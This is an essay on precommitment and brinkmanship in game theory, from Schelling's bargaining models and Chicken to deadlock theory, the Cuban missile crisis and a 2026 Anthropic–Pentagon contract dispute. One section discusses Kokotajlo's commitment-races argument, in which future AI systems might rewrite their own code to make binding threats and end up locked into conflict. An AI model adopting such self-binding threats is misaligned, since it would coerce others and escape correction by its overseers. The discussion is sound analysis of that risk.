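# When Binding Yourself in Advance Backfires: Threats, Brinkmanship and Mistaken Pledges

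## What precommitment is and why it can help

Precommitment means removing one of your own later options, or making it less attractive, in order to change what you or others will do. A dieter who bets a friend that he will keep to his diet has precommitted, and so has a general who burns the bridge behind his own army. Economists began to analyse the practice in the mid-1950s, and scholars of war, addiction and constitutions later did so too. Some AI companies now make related pledges to stop training or releasing models if their safeguards fall short.

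In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster examines cases where people end up better off for having fewer options. He grants that these are exceptions, and that in most of everyday life people rightly want more options, such as more money, more jobs to choose from, and rewards sooner rather than later.

A plan is weaker than a precommitment. Someone who decides on Monday to stay in on Friday still has every option he had before, and none has become harder to take. In *Rational self-commitment*, Verbeek imagines a Ulysses whose drunken friends will come to fetch him in the evening. If he will still prefer to stay home when they arrive, he can simply decline, and the earlier decision seems to serve no purpose. If he foresees that he will give in, he has made a prediction, which won't keep him at home either but does give him a reason to lock the door and hand over the key.

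A statement of intent tells other people about a plan, but it binds the speaker only as far as he would lose something by going back on it, which is often very little. However, Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that a loud declaration can be a commitment by itself if the speaker would lose intolerable prestige by retreating and everyone would know that he had retreated. Someone who has only a plan, or has announced one with nothing to lose by dropping it, is still free to decide when the moment comes.

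### Binding your later self and binding other people's expectations

The standard illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and live, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs for release. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The usual answer is the earlier one, because he knew the song would distort his later judgement. That answer is much less persuasive when the later self has simply learned something, which is a problem for pledges that rest on a forecast.

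Elster gives passion, changing preferences and time-inconsistency (ranking the same options differently as the moment of choice approaches) as reasons for this kind of self-binding. People bind themselves by discarding an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying access to it, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists.

Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the other branch of the subject, was at first interested in binding oneself as a way of moving somebody else. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces how he began with negotiations over foreign aid, carried the idea into nuclear strategy, and only in the 1970s turned the same tactics inward, to smokers and overeaters. (Another economist, Robert Strotz, had already written in 1955–56 of consumers who "precommit" their future spending.)

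Ulysses's ropes hold whether or not the Sirens know about them, but a bargainer gains nothing by binding himself unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. Otherwise, Schelling calls the device a "needless surrender of flexibility". Ulysses also expects to be tempted, whereas a person who makes a threat hopes that nobody will ever test it.

In practice, people mix binding themselves with binding others. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which includes his chapter, Elster recalls an objection from his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that political actors only try to bind others, never themselves. Elster thinks this is too strong, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He notes that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

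### Threats and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) uses the word "threat" more narrowly than in ordinary speech. He means a statement that you will do something if a certain event happens, even though you would then clearly prefer not to do it. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. If he says he will call the police, he is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway.

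Once the trespasser has ignored the threat, the householder has no reason to carry it out except that he said he would. The trespasser can work this out beforehand. A threat or promise is credible when others expect its maker to carry it out. A threat in Schelling's sense becomes credible only after its maker has done something to change his own later choice.

This is also why discretion weakens a threat. Suppose a government says that it will punish another government's "serious" violations without defining the word. When a violation comes, both governments will want to find that it was not serious, and the would-be violator knows this in advance. For maximum credibility, Schelling therefore advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible and tying the threat to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it.

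A promise is a commitment made to another party, who can hold the promiser to it or release him. It matters whenever a bargain leaves one side with a later incentive to cheat. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to it. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his victim and a victim who would gladly swear silence, but they can't find a way to make the oath binding. Threats often need to be paired with promises. A government that wants spies to come forward must promise immunity to those who do, as well as threaten to hunt down those who don't.

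### How losing an option can win a bargain

Schelling's 1956 essay starts with a puzzle about haggling. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. If both know this, each knows the other could give way and still gain, so nothing in the situation settles the price.

The buyer could instead make an enforceable, public bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. The seller must then sell for $16,000 or keep the house, and unless he is spiteful he will sell. The buyer gets the lowest price the seller would accept because he has made every higher price worse for himself. Schelling concludes that in bargaining "weakness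 is often strength", and that freedom may amount to freedom to capitulate. The press release for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, which he shared, describes the tactic as a party "overtly worsening its own options". It has to be done overtly because the bet influences the seller only if he knows about it.

There are several ways to precommit, and the simplest is physical. A driver can speed up until he can no longer stop, so that the other driver, if he realises this, has to give way. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev describes how Hernán Cortés, whose men were talking of going back to Cuba, ordered nine of his twelve ships run aground and stripped. The famous burning of the ships never took place. The case is a slightly awkward example of self-binding, because the people whose retreat Cortés cut off were largely his own reluctant soldiers.

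Contracts are tidier but less secure, because a contractual commitment holds only to the extent that the other party to the contract is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. The seller in Schelling's story could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third person will collect nothing.

Delegation means handing the decision to someone with fixed instructions or different incentives. A buyer's agent cannot offer more than $16,000 if that is all the board has authorised and the board cannot meet again for months. Similarly, American negotiators gain a firm position if Congress has limited by law what they may offer and will not reconvene in time to change it. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

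Reputation is another way to commit, and Schelling thought it was sometimes the only one available. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would come back with less than $2. That makes it hard for the leaders to accept less. Both the demand and the result must be public for this to work, so an opponent can weaken the commitment by insisting on secret talks or by adding fringe benefits until nobody can tell who gave way.

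Schelling showed that precommitment can work, but it is less clear how often people use it deliberately. He admitted that an observer can seldom tell a calculated commitment from an intuitive or accidental one. Slantchev reports that the political scientists Snyder and Diesing searched their set of international crises for a leader who had irrevocably cut off his own retreat and found no unambiguous case. He takes their doubts to extend to commitments that stake honour or reputation. Leaders seem to want to keep the final decision on war for themselves, even when giving it up would strengthen their bargaining position.

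### The game of Chicken

The logic is easiest to see in Chicken, a two-player game in which each player wants the other to yield, but both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other to see who will swerve. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second; higher is better.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
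| A stands firm | 4, 1 | −6, −6 |

A does better by standing firm if B yields (4 against 3), and by yielding if B stands firm (1 against −6). A's best choice therefore depends on a guess about B, and B is in the same position. If the chance that the other player stands firm is *p*, standing firm is worth 4 − 10*p* on average and yielding is worth 3 − 2*p*, so a player should yield when *p* is above one in eight.

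Suppose A now moves first and commits by removing its own option of yielding while B watches. B no longer has to guess what A will do. Standing firm would give B −6 and yielding would give B 1, so B yields and A gets 4. A is better off for having given up an option, even though B's options are unchanged. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes this kind of commitment as equivalent to having the first move. He also points out that, unlike the fastest runner in a race, the winner does not win automatically. A still depends on B to make the sensible choice.

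A can commit without making yielding impossible, by attaching a large enough penalty to it. Against a firm opponent, A prefers yielding to collision by 7 points, so the penalty must exceed 7. With a penalty of 5, A would still rather yield (1 − 5 = −4) than collide (−6), and if B knows this, B can hold out.

Unlike a flat commitment, a threat or a promise depends on what the other player does. Using the same payoffs, suppose B has to choose first and A can bind itself to copy B's choice. "If you stand firm, so will I" is a threat, because carrying it out would give A −6 when it could have had 1. "If you yield, so will I" is a promise, because keeping it would give A 3 when it could have had 4. If B believes both, it yields, since it then gets 3 instead of −6. A also gets 3, which is less than it would get by committing outright to stand firm, while B gets more than it would in that case.

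It is worth asking how sure A should be before committing outright. Say that the commitment either works, for 4, or ends in collision, for −6. If the two would otherwise both have yielded, for 3 each, A needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success to come out ahead. If A would otherwise have been the one to give way, for 1, better than 70 per cent is enough. Those are high bars, and the neat result that the first to commit gets 4 clears them only by assuming several things that A cannot take for granted:

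- B sees the commitment in time. If B misses it, A has given up the chance to yield and got no influence over B in return.
- B has not already committed. If B has, neither can back down and both get −6.
- B is still able to yield. If B has lost control of events, A's pressure only raises the shared risk of a collision that neither of them wants.
- Both know the payoffs. If A has misjudged what B wants, B may profit from the very act to which A is bound, and may set out to provoke it.
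- The payoffs stay as they are. If they change after A has committed, A must go on doing something for which the reasons have gone.

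## When both sides commit

Schelling saw the danger in his own tactic. In the 1956 essay he imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. Two people bargaining face to face would race to speak first, and the slower one could only take the offer or leave it. But suppose they bargain by letter, and each oath binds on signature. The buyer of the house signs for $16,000 and posts his letter. Before it arrives, the seller signs for $19,000. Many prices would have suited them both, but now they can't trade. They have made incompatible commitments, which lead to a breakdown if both parties keep them.

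One party can also cause a breakdown alone by committing to more than the other can concede. Schelling counted this among the risks of all the tactics he described, including the union leaders' public demand for $2 an hour. He suggested that if both sides fear a stalemate, they may agree to negotiate in secret so that neither can stake its reputation on a demand.

### Why rational bargainers still reach deadlock

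Crossed letters could be just bad luck, so they don't show whether sensible bargainers who foresee the danger would still run into it. The economist Vincent Crawford gave the first formal answer to that question in 1982, and Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates his model in a slightly simpler form. Two players divide a pie of size 1 and announce their demands at the same moment. If the demands add up to no more than the pie, each player gets what he asked for and they split whatever is left. If the demands add up to more, each player privately learns how much he would lose by backing down, then either sticks to his demand or accepts what the other offered. If both stick, both get nothing.

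In the basic version, the cost of backing down is either zero or more than the whole pie, and it is high with probability *q*. A player with a high cost always sticks to his demand, since giving in would cost him more than he could receive. If both have high costs, they lose the pie, although neither has made an error of reasoning. Each gambled by making a demand before he knew how costly it would be to back down. Union leaders who stir up their members take a similar gamble, because they can't be sure how angry the members will be if the leaders settle for less.

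Dutta shows why the players don't both ask for less when *q* is below one half, even though doing so might seem safer. A given player is the only one who cannot retreat with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and neither can retreat with probability *q*². At *q* = 0.3 those figures are 21 and 9 per cent. From any pair of compatible demands, at least one player then does better by asking for more, so every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone) carries some risk of deadlock. Crawford's own result was that the risk is unavoidable when high costs are unlikely. The cut-off of one half comes from Dutta's version.

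When high costs are likely, deadlock is not inevitable, but it can be very frequent. At *q* = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which each player demands 95 per cent of the pie and they lose the pie 81 per cent of the time. Neither player wants to switch to a compatible demand, because that would mean settling for 5 per cent.

Each of Crawford's players privately knows their own cost of retreat, and economists often blame such private information when bargaining fails. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that deadlock can occur without it. In their model a commitment either holds or fails by chance, and both players know the odds. An earlier version, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), deals with commitments that never fail but cost a little to make. A player does best to commit to demanding everything if the other side has stayed flexible, but gains nothing by paying for a commitment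 if the other side has already committed to taking everything. Two of the possible outcomes therefore give one party the whole pie. The only outcome that treats both alike is much worse. If uncommitted bargainers would split the pie equally and committing costs 1 per cent of it, each commits with a probability of 98 per cent, and they reach deadlock about 96 per cent of the time. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only workable alternative to costly conflict was for one party to have authority over the other.

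If commitments sometimes fail, even the one-sided outcomes disappear, and both parties try for everything. Suppose each attempt holds with probability *q*, and ignore the small cost of making it. When both sides attempt, each expects (1 − *q*²)/2 of the pie. Someone who abstains while the other attempts gets half the pie if the attempt fails and nothing if it holds, for an expected share of (1 − *q*)/2. Attempting is better by *q*(1 − *q*)/2, which is positive for every *q* between 0 and 1. At *q* = 0.9, an attempt is worth 9.5 per cent of the pie and abstaining is worth 5 per cent, so both attempt, and both end with nothing 81 per cent of the time.

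If your rival demands everything, you have nothing to lose by committing too. Miettinen and Perea (2010) write in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* that even small loopholes in the rival's commitment "invite betting on being the only one to succeed".

### The same choice in Chicken

In Chicken, a player who yields to a committed rival does have something to lose, because yielding is worth 1 and a collision −6. Suppose each player may try to commit without seeing whether the other has, and an attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If neither attempt succeeds, both players yield and get 3. If only one succeeds, that player gets 4 and the other yields and gets 1. If both succeed, they collide.

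When both players attempt to commit, each expects −6*s*² + 5*s*(1 − *s*) + 3(1 − *s*)², which simplifies to 3 − *s* − 8*s*². A player who abstains while the other attempts expects 3 − 2*s*, and one who attempts while the other abstains expects 3 + *s*.

| Your expected payoff | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attempts | 3 | 3 |
| Only you attempt | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Only the other attempts | 2.8 | 2 |
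| Both attempt | 2.82 | 0.5 |

An attempt to commit matters only if it sticks. If it does, you gain 1 when the other player's attempt has failed (4 instead of 3) and lose 7 when theirs has stuck too (−6 instead of 1). Attempting is therefore worthwhile against a rival who also attempts whenever *s* is below 1/8, and it is always worthwhile against a rival who abstains. So when *s* is below 1/8, both players attempt whatever each expects of the other, and both get less on average than the 3 they would have had if nobody could commit.

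At *s* = 0.1, a player whose opponent tries to commit gets 2.82 by trying too and 2.80 by abstaining. That small difference is enough to make both try, and each loses 0.18 compared with mutual restraint. Half of that loss comes from collisions, although they happen only once in a hundred times, and half from the one-sided outcomes, which are worth 5 in total instead of 6. An agreement to abstain wouldn't hold without enforcement, since each player could get 3.1 instead of 3 by breaking it.

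When *s* is above 1/8, your best choice depends on what the other player does. At *s* = 0.5, you want to attempt if the other player abstains and to abstain if the other attempts, and the worst result for both is that both attempt. Deciding whether to commit is now itself a game of Chicken, so each player again has to guess what the other will do. If nothing distinguishes the two players, the balanced solution is for each to attempt with probability 1/(8*s*), which is one time in four at *s* = 0.5. For any *s* above 1/8, each then ends up bound one time in eight, they collide one time in 64, and both expect 2.75. A more reliable way of committing therefore makes the players attempt it less often but leaves them no better off.

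### When the deadlock goes away

These results depend on some strong assumptions, including that the size of one side's demand has no effect on the other's willingness to give in. Dutta drops that assumption in a revised model where the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. A greedier demand then leaves the rival less to accept, so the rival is more likely to hold out and the greedier party tends to give way. Each side therefore wants to demand slightly less than the other. Deadlock disappears if both face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

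Dutta thinks the costs of retreat often do become public in political disputes. His example is the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who made demands about an anti-corruption bill that the government had rejected. Nobody knew beforehand how opinion would swing. When huge crowds came out for Hazare, everyone could see that he had more to lose by retreating than the government did, and the government backed down.

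The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. Miettinen and Perea let both sides commit before every round of bargaining, but each commitment lapses when the round ends, and both know whose turn it is to make an offer. The party making the offer then has no reason to commit, and the two sides agree at once, on terms that favour the party receiving the offer. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments last longer and wear off at random. The two sides start with incompatible offers and wait until one side's commitment wears off. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms are.

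The experimental evidence is more reassuring than the theory. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One proposed a division and the other could reject it, in which case the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version of the game, both could first commit, simultaneously and irrevocably, to a minimum share. Both mostly committed to about half, although the standard assumption that players care only about money implies that the responder should commit to 10 euros and the proposer shouldn't commit at all. In the later rounds, pairs who could commit lost almost no money, whereas pairs who could not still lost a good deal through rejected offers.

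So the freedom to commit does not automatically lead to deadlock. But the conditions were close to ideal. Commitments were certain to hold, so nobody had reason to gamble that the other side's would fail. The players had several rounds to learn, and an equal split of 12 euros is obvious. Two governments arguing over a border, or a company and a ministry arguing over a contract, may have no obvious halfway point and may get only one try.

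### Commitment races

In all these models the players choose whether to commit, but not when. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers timing in *The Commitment Races problem*. He argues that parties can get into a commitment race, in which each hurries to commit before the other and so commits before it has learned enough. He is thinking mainly of future AI systems, though his argument starts from ordinary Chicken.

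Kokotajlo begins with agents who choose solely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they will give in to a credible threat, however unfair, unless doing so would invite too many more threats.

Whoever commits first can therefore largely dictate what the other does. An agent gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so A is first if B finds out about A's commitment before making its own, even if A's commitment isn't earlier by the clock.

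Learning takes time, though. Each agent would like to study the situation and the other agent before doing anything irreversible, but the other may commit while it is still studying. Each therefore has a reason to commit sooner than it otherwise would, although both would be better off if they both waited.

Finally, commitments made early, without knowledge of each other, may be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. These are two mathematical rules for dividing gains, and they can give different answers. When the systems meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

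The argument also implies that an agent may want to avoid learning what the other has done. In Chicken, if B finds out that A has committed, B's best choice is to yield for 1. If B makes sure it can't find out, and A knows this, A has nothing to gain by committing. Schelling had noticed the same thing about his letter-writers. The one who cannot receive messages may have the advantage, as long as the other knows he can't. But B's ignorance protects it only if A learns of it before committing. If A has already committed, B goes ahead without knowing this and gets −6.

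Kokotajlo argues that the race makes agents commit before they are clever enough to see the disaster coming. This is right but incomplete, because the fear of a collision also slows the race down. With the Chicken payoffs, an agent that expects both sides to yield if neither commits should hold back once it thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that the other has already committed. Whether the hurry or the caution is stronger depends on the stakes and on each agent's beliefs, and Kokotajlo doesn't try to measure either.

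Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system might commit itself by altering its own code, that others might find its commitment easier to believe, and that reputation might restrain it less than it restrains people. He presents these points tentatively, and they concern machines that don't yet exist in the form he describes. They also suggest why the problem is milder for people, who are mostly bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make the threat credible.

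### Ways out, and their limits

The most direct answer is to refuse to reward commitments made to exploit you. If A knows that B won't yield to such a commitment, A has no reason to make one. B doesn't have to refuse every time. If both would otherwise have yielded, committing outright in Chicken benefits A only if B yields more than nine times in ten, so B can deter A with a known policy of refusing slightly more than one time in ten.

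Refusing only occasionally also limits the damage when two parties honestly disagree about what counts as exploitation, which is how Kokotajlo's two AI systems end up at war, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. The policy is itself a commitment, and it can deter A only if A knows about it before acting. If A is already bound, B loses 7 points with every refusal and deters nobody, except perhaps others who are watching.

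A party can also make its commitment depend on the other's. Offering "I will yield if you bind yourself to yield too" gives each side a payoff of 3 if the other accepts, and the party making the offer risks nothing if the other refuses. Both must be able to check what the other has bound itself to do, which is easier with a published contract than with a government's intentions. If each side says it will bind itself only after the other has, neither ever does. A rule such as "I will stand firm unless you have already committed" avoids collisions, but it gives the rival a reason to commit first.

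A delay before commitments bind would solve the problem of Schelling's crossed letters. Suppose every oath took effect a week after it was signed, and two incompatible oaths signed within the same week cancelled each other. The buyer and the seller would both find out in time and could go back to haggling. Somebody would have to enforce the delay, though, because a bargainer who could bind himself at once would gain by doing so. The cancellation would also have to be automatic. If each side merely had the right to withdraw, each would wait for the other to do so, and they would be playing Chicken again until the week ran out.

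Researchers who study bargaining between AI systems have also proposed safe Pareto improvements, in which the parties agree to change the game so that everyone does at least as well as they would have in the original, however they would have played it. For instance, two drivers could agree to replace any head-on collision with a scrape that harms each of them much less, and change nothing else. They can agree to this even if they can't agree on who should yield.

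Making a collision milder also makes the players more willing to risk one. Take the game of attempted commitments with *s* = 0.2, where each player expects 2.75, and suppose a collision now gives each player −2 instead of −6. If both bargain as before, each expects about 2.81. But if they take account of the new payoffs, each will find it worth attempting a commitment every time, and their expected payoff falls to 2.64, below the original 2.75. For the milder collision to be a safe improvement, both must bind themselves to bargain as if a collision still gave them −6, and each must trust that the other has done so.

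### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) looks at first like a clear case of incompatible commitments. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's later account of the background. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to put the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

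TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute* reports a statement Amodei made that day. He said the Department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems if the safeguards stayed, and to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label he said the government had previously reserved for adversaries of the United States.

On the day of the deadline, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to make the designation. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the same day, reported that months of negotiations had ended in an impasse over two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company said it supported all other lawful uses of AI for national security. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the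 Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported for the Associated Press that the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September. Over the summer, a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, in a case about a parallel designation under a different rule. Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued in November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

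Parts of this follow the theory closely. Each side had said publicly what it would not accept, and their positions were incompatible. Each also had reason to fear that retreating would hurt it in later negotiations. Schelling observed that a bargainer gains strength by pointing to other negotiations that a concession would prejudice. The Department was demanding the same wording from AI companies in general, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged the others to ask for one. Anthropic would have found it hard to defend any other limit on the use of its models after giving up these two under a three-day deadline. In the end, the Department began to remove a system it had been using, and Anthropic lost a customer.

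The timing doesn't fit, however, because the two sides had negotiated for months and each knew the other's position before the deadline. In the simple version of Chicken, a player who sees that the other has committed gives way. Neither side did, which suggests that each doubted the other's firmness, or that backing down had become too damaging for both, as in Crawford's model. It could also mean that this wasn't a game of Chicken.

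In Chicken, each side would rather yield than have a breakdown, but nothing in the public record establishes that either Anthropic or the Department had this preference. Anthropic may have preferred losing the contract to dropping its two exceptions. The Department, which could turn to other suppliers, may have preferred losing Claude to letting a company limit its lawful operations. If so, no deal was acceptable to both, however they bargained. Anthropic's conduct after the break is consistent with this reading. In a further statement in March, it apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post, said it had no interest in escalating, and agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, but it did not withdraw either exception. However, the two had worked together under a contract containing these limits, so at some point both must have preferred that arrangement to having no deal.

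The designation fits the model worst. When bargaining breaks down in Crawford's model, both sides simply go without the pie. The Department went further than ending a contract and barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Whether the Department was carrying out a threat depends on its reasons, and the courts have disagreed about those. The appeals court's majority accepted that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block uses that the Department considered authorised. On that view, the designation was a precaution that the Department wanted to take anyway, and announcing it beforehand was what Schelling would call a warning. The California judge's finding that it was punishment is closer to a threat in Schelling's sense, made to force a concession and carried out when that failed.

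## Brinkmanship and the deliberate use of shared risk

In Chicken, a player can win by removing its own option of yielding, but a government facing a nuclear-armed rival can hardly do that. It can announce that it will start a nuclear war unless the rival withdraws, but it would be destroying itself over whatever is in dispute, and both governments know that it could still hold back. The worse the disaster, the harder the threat is to believe. Saying "we might" instead of "we will" doesn't help because, as Schelling points out, the government is then admitting that it will still have a choice, and the rival can guess what it will choose.

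His solution is "the threat that leaves something to chance". The government does something that might lead to war whether it wants one or not, such as sending troops into a disputed area, rather than threatening to start the war itself. It then leaves the rival to end the danger by giving way. This is brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls in order to make the other side yield.

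### Two climbers on one rope

Schelling pictures two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. The ground curves down towards the drop, getting steeper, and the footing is uneven, so nobody can tell exactly how dangerous the next step is. A climber who moves a little way down makes it more likely that both will fall. This is a believable threat because he can take the step without choosing to fall. If the edge were sharp and the ground firm, either climber could stand safely right beside it, and a threat to jump would be absurd.

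Governments can lose control of a crisis in many ways. Schelling mentions false alarms, misunderstood orders and decisions that depend on who happens to be in the room. He used this risk to reinterpret the role of the American troops then stationed in Europe. People called them a "trip wire" that would bring the United States into any war there, and argued about whether it would work. Schelling compared them to a series of wires, each carrying some chance of general war, with the chance rising as an invader crossed one after another. Troops with little hope of winning a local battle could therefore still deter an attack.

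In brinkmanship, the uncertainty has to be about events. A government that instead tries to keep its rival guessing about its intentions is again saying only "we might".

### How much risk is enough

Let *q* be the probability that disaster follows if the target of the threat refuses to yield. Suppose the target would lose 10 by yielding and 100 in a disaster. Its average loss from refusing is then 100*q*, so it yields only if *q* is above 0.10. In general, the target yields only if *q* exceeds its loss from yielding divided by its loss in a disaster.

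The threatener has to consider that the threat may fail. Let *t* be the probability that the target never yields, whatever the risk. The target may want the prize more than anyone realised, may already have committed itself, or may have lost control of the allies who would have to withdraw. If the threatener gains *W* when the target yields and loses *D* in a disaster, its expected gain from success is (1 − *t*)*W* and its expected loss from failure is *tqD*. The threat is worth making only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so *q* must be below (1 − *t*)*W*/(*tD*).

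With *W* = 20, *D* = 200 and *t* = 0.4, that ceiling is 12/80, or 0.15. Any risk between 0.10 and 0.15 will persuade a target that can be persuaded and leave the threatener better off on average than doing nothing. The threatener should choose a risk just above 0.10, because a higher risk adds danger without persuading any more targets. Threatening certain disaster would be worthwhile only if *t* were below 1/11.

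Suppose the threatener settles on a risk of 0.12, to be on the safe side:

| Chance that the target never yields (*t*) | Highest *q* worth threatening | Average result of threatening *q* = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | +11.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | +2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | −6.4 |

At *t* = 0.6 the ceiling is below the 0.10 needed to move the target, so no threat is worth making. A threatener that believes *t* is 0.4 when it is 0.6 will make a threat that looks sound and lose 6.4 on average. It may not discover the mistake, because most refusals will not end in disaster.

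The threatener could also misjudge the target's cost of yielding. If that cost is 15 rather than 10, the target yields only when *q* is above 0.15, so a risk of 0.12 is too low and the threatener loses 24 on average. It could guard against this by choosing a higher *q*, but that would make it worse off if *t* turned out to be higher than it thought.

The two conditions are also difficult to apply because they concern different risks. The target decides according to the risk it perceives, but both sides are exposed to the actual risk. If the target thinks *q* is 0.05 when it is really 0.15, the threatener runs the full danger and gains nothing from it.

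Schelling's derivation also assumes that *t* stays the same however large the threat is, but some targets who would defy a risk of 0.12 would probably give way at 0.30. Raising the risk may therefore persuade more targets, but the threat does more damage when it fails.

### Threats that are already running

In the discussion so far, the disaster can happen only after a refusal, which suits a threat meant to stop someone from acting. Schelling distinguishes this from a threat meant to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. That kind of threat often has to begin before the target has had a chance to respond.

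He imagines a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver speeds up and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Words alone would not convince the hitchhiker, so the driver has to drive dangerously, and they may crash before the hitchhiker has understood the demand. Even a successful threat therefore carries some risk of disaster, which the driver must take into account. If the car were safe at any speed below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, he would have nothing to threaten with.

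Governments can do something similar by creating a risk of disaster that continues each day until the other side complies. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent a day and the target again loses 10 by yielding and 100 in a disaster. If the target is sure the threatener will never stop, it should yield at once, because waiting only adds to the danger. But if it thinks there is more than about an 18 per cent chance that the threatener will give up within a day, it does better to wait. The threatener can reason the same way about the target.

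Schelling says the threatener would ideally turn on a device that spins a roulette wheel and starts a war if the wrong number comes up. Nobody could switch it off until the target complied. A real government can usually call off whatever it has started, so the two sides may wait each other out while the risk mounts.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would remove them. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the crisis as a game of Chicken played in real time.

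In their model, each side decides every day from 16 to 28 October whether to concede. A side that concedes loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both hold out, the probability of catastrophe starts at 1 per cent and reaches 20 per cent on 24 October, 75 per cent on 27 October and 100 per cent on the last day, when an American invasion would have gone ahead. Each side alone knows how much it would lose in a catastrophe, and that loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A side that would lose less than 1 never concedes, so *t* is 10 per cent.

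Dixit and colleagues report a total chance of disaster of 58 per cent, but multiplying their daily figures through gives about 16 per cent. By 24 October only sides with a loss below about 3.5 are still holding out, so at most one pair in eight (0.35 × 0.35) gets that far. If a contest does reach 24 October, as the real one did, the remaining chance of disaster is about 35 per cent.

That falls within the range of "between one out of three and even" that others later attributed to Kennedy. But the economists chose their daily risks partly to fit what Kennedy had said, and they stress that the inputs are informed guesses, so the match is not independent confirmation. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, and his immediate superiors had put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, reasoning that American nuclear superiority left Khrushchev no choice.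 Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates had been right, because he had not known at the time how far the leaders were losing control.

The same model gives some reason to doubt that raising the risk gradually makes brinkmanship safer. If the two sides had faced a single choice between conceding and certain catastrophe, catastrophe would have followed 10 per cent of the time. Spreading the risk over thirteen days makes it easier to hold out for one more day, so more contests end in catastrophe.

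The record of events is better evidence than any of these numbers. Much of what happened was outside the leaders' control:

- The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, although Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had explicitly told it to use a softer approach.
- On 27 October the officers of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo after the Americans had warned them to surface. Three officers had to agree, and one, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.
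- A local Soviet commander, reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, had an American U-2 spy plane shot down over Cuba that day.
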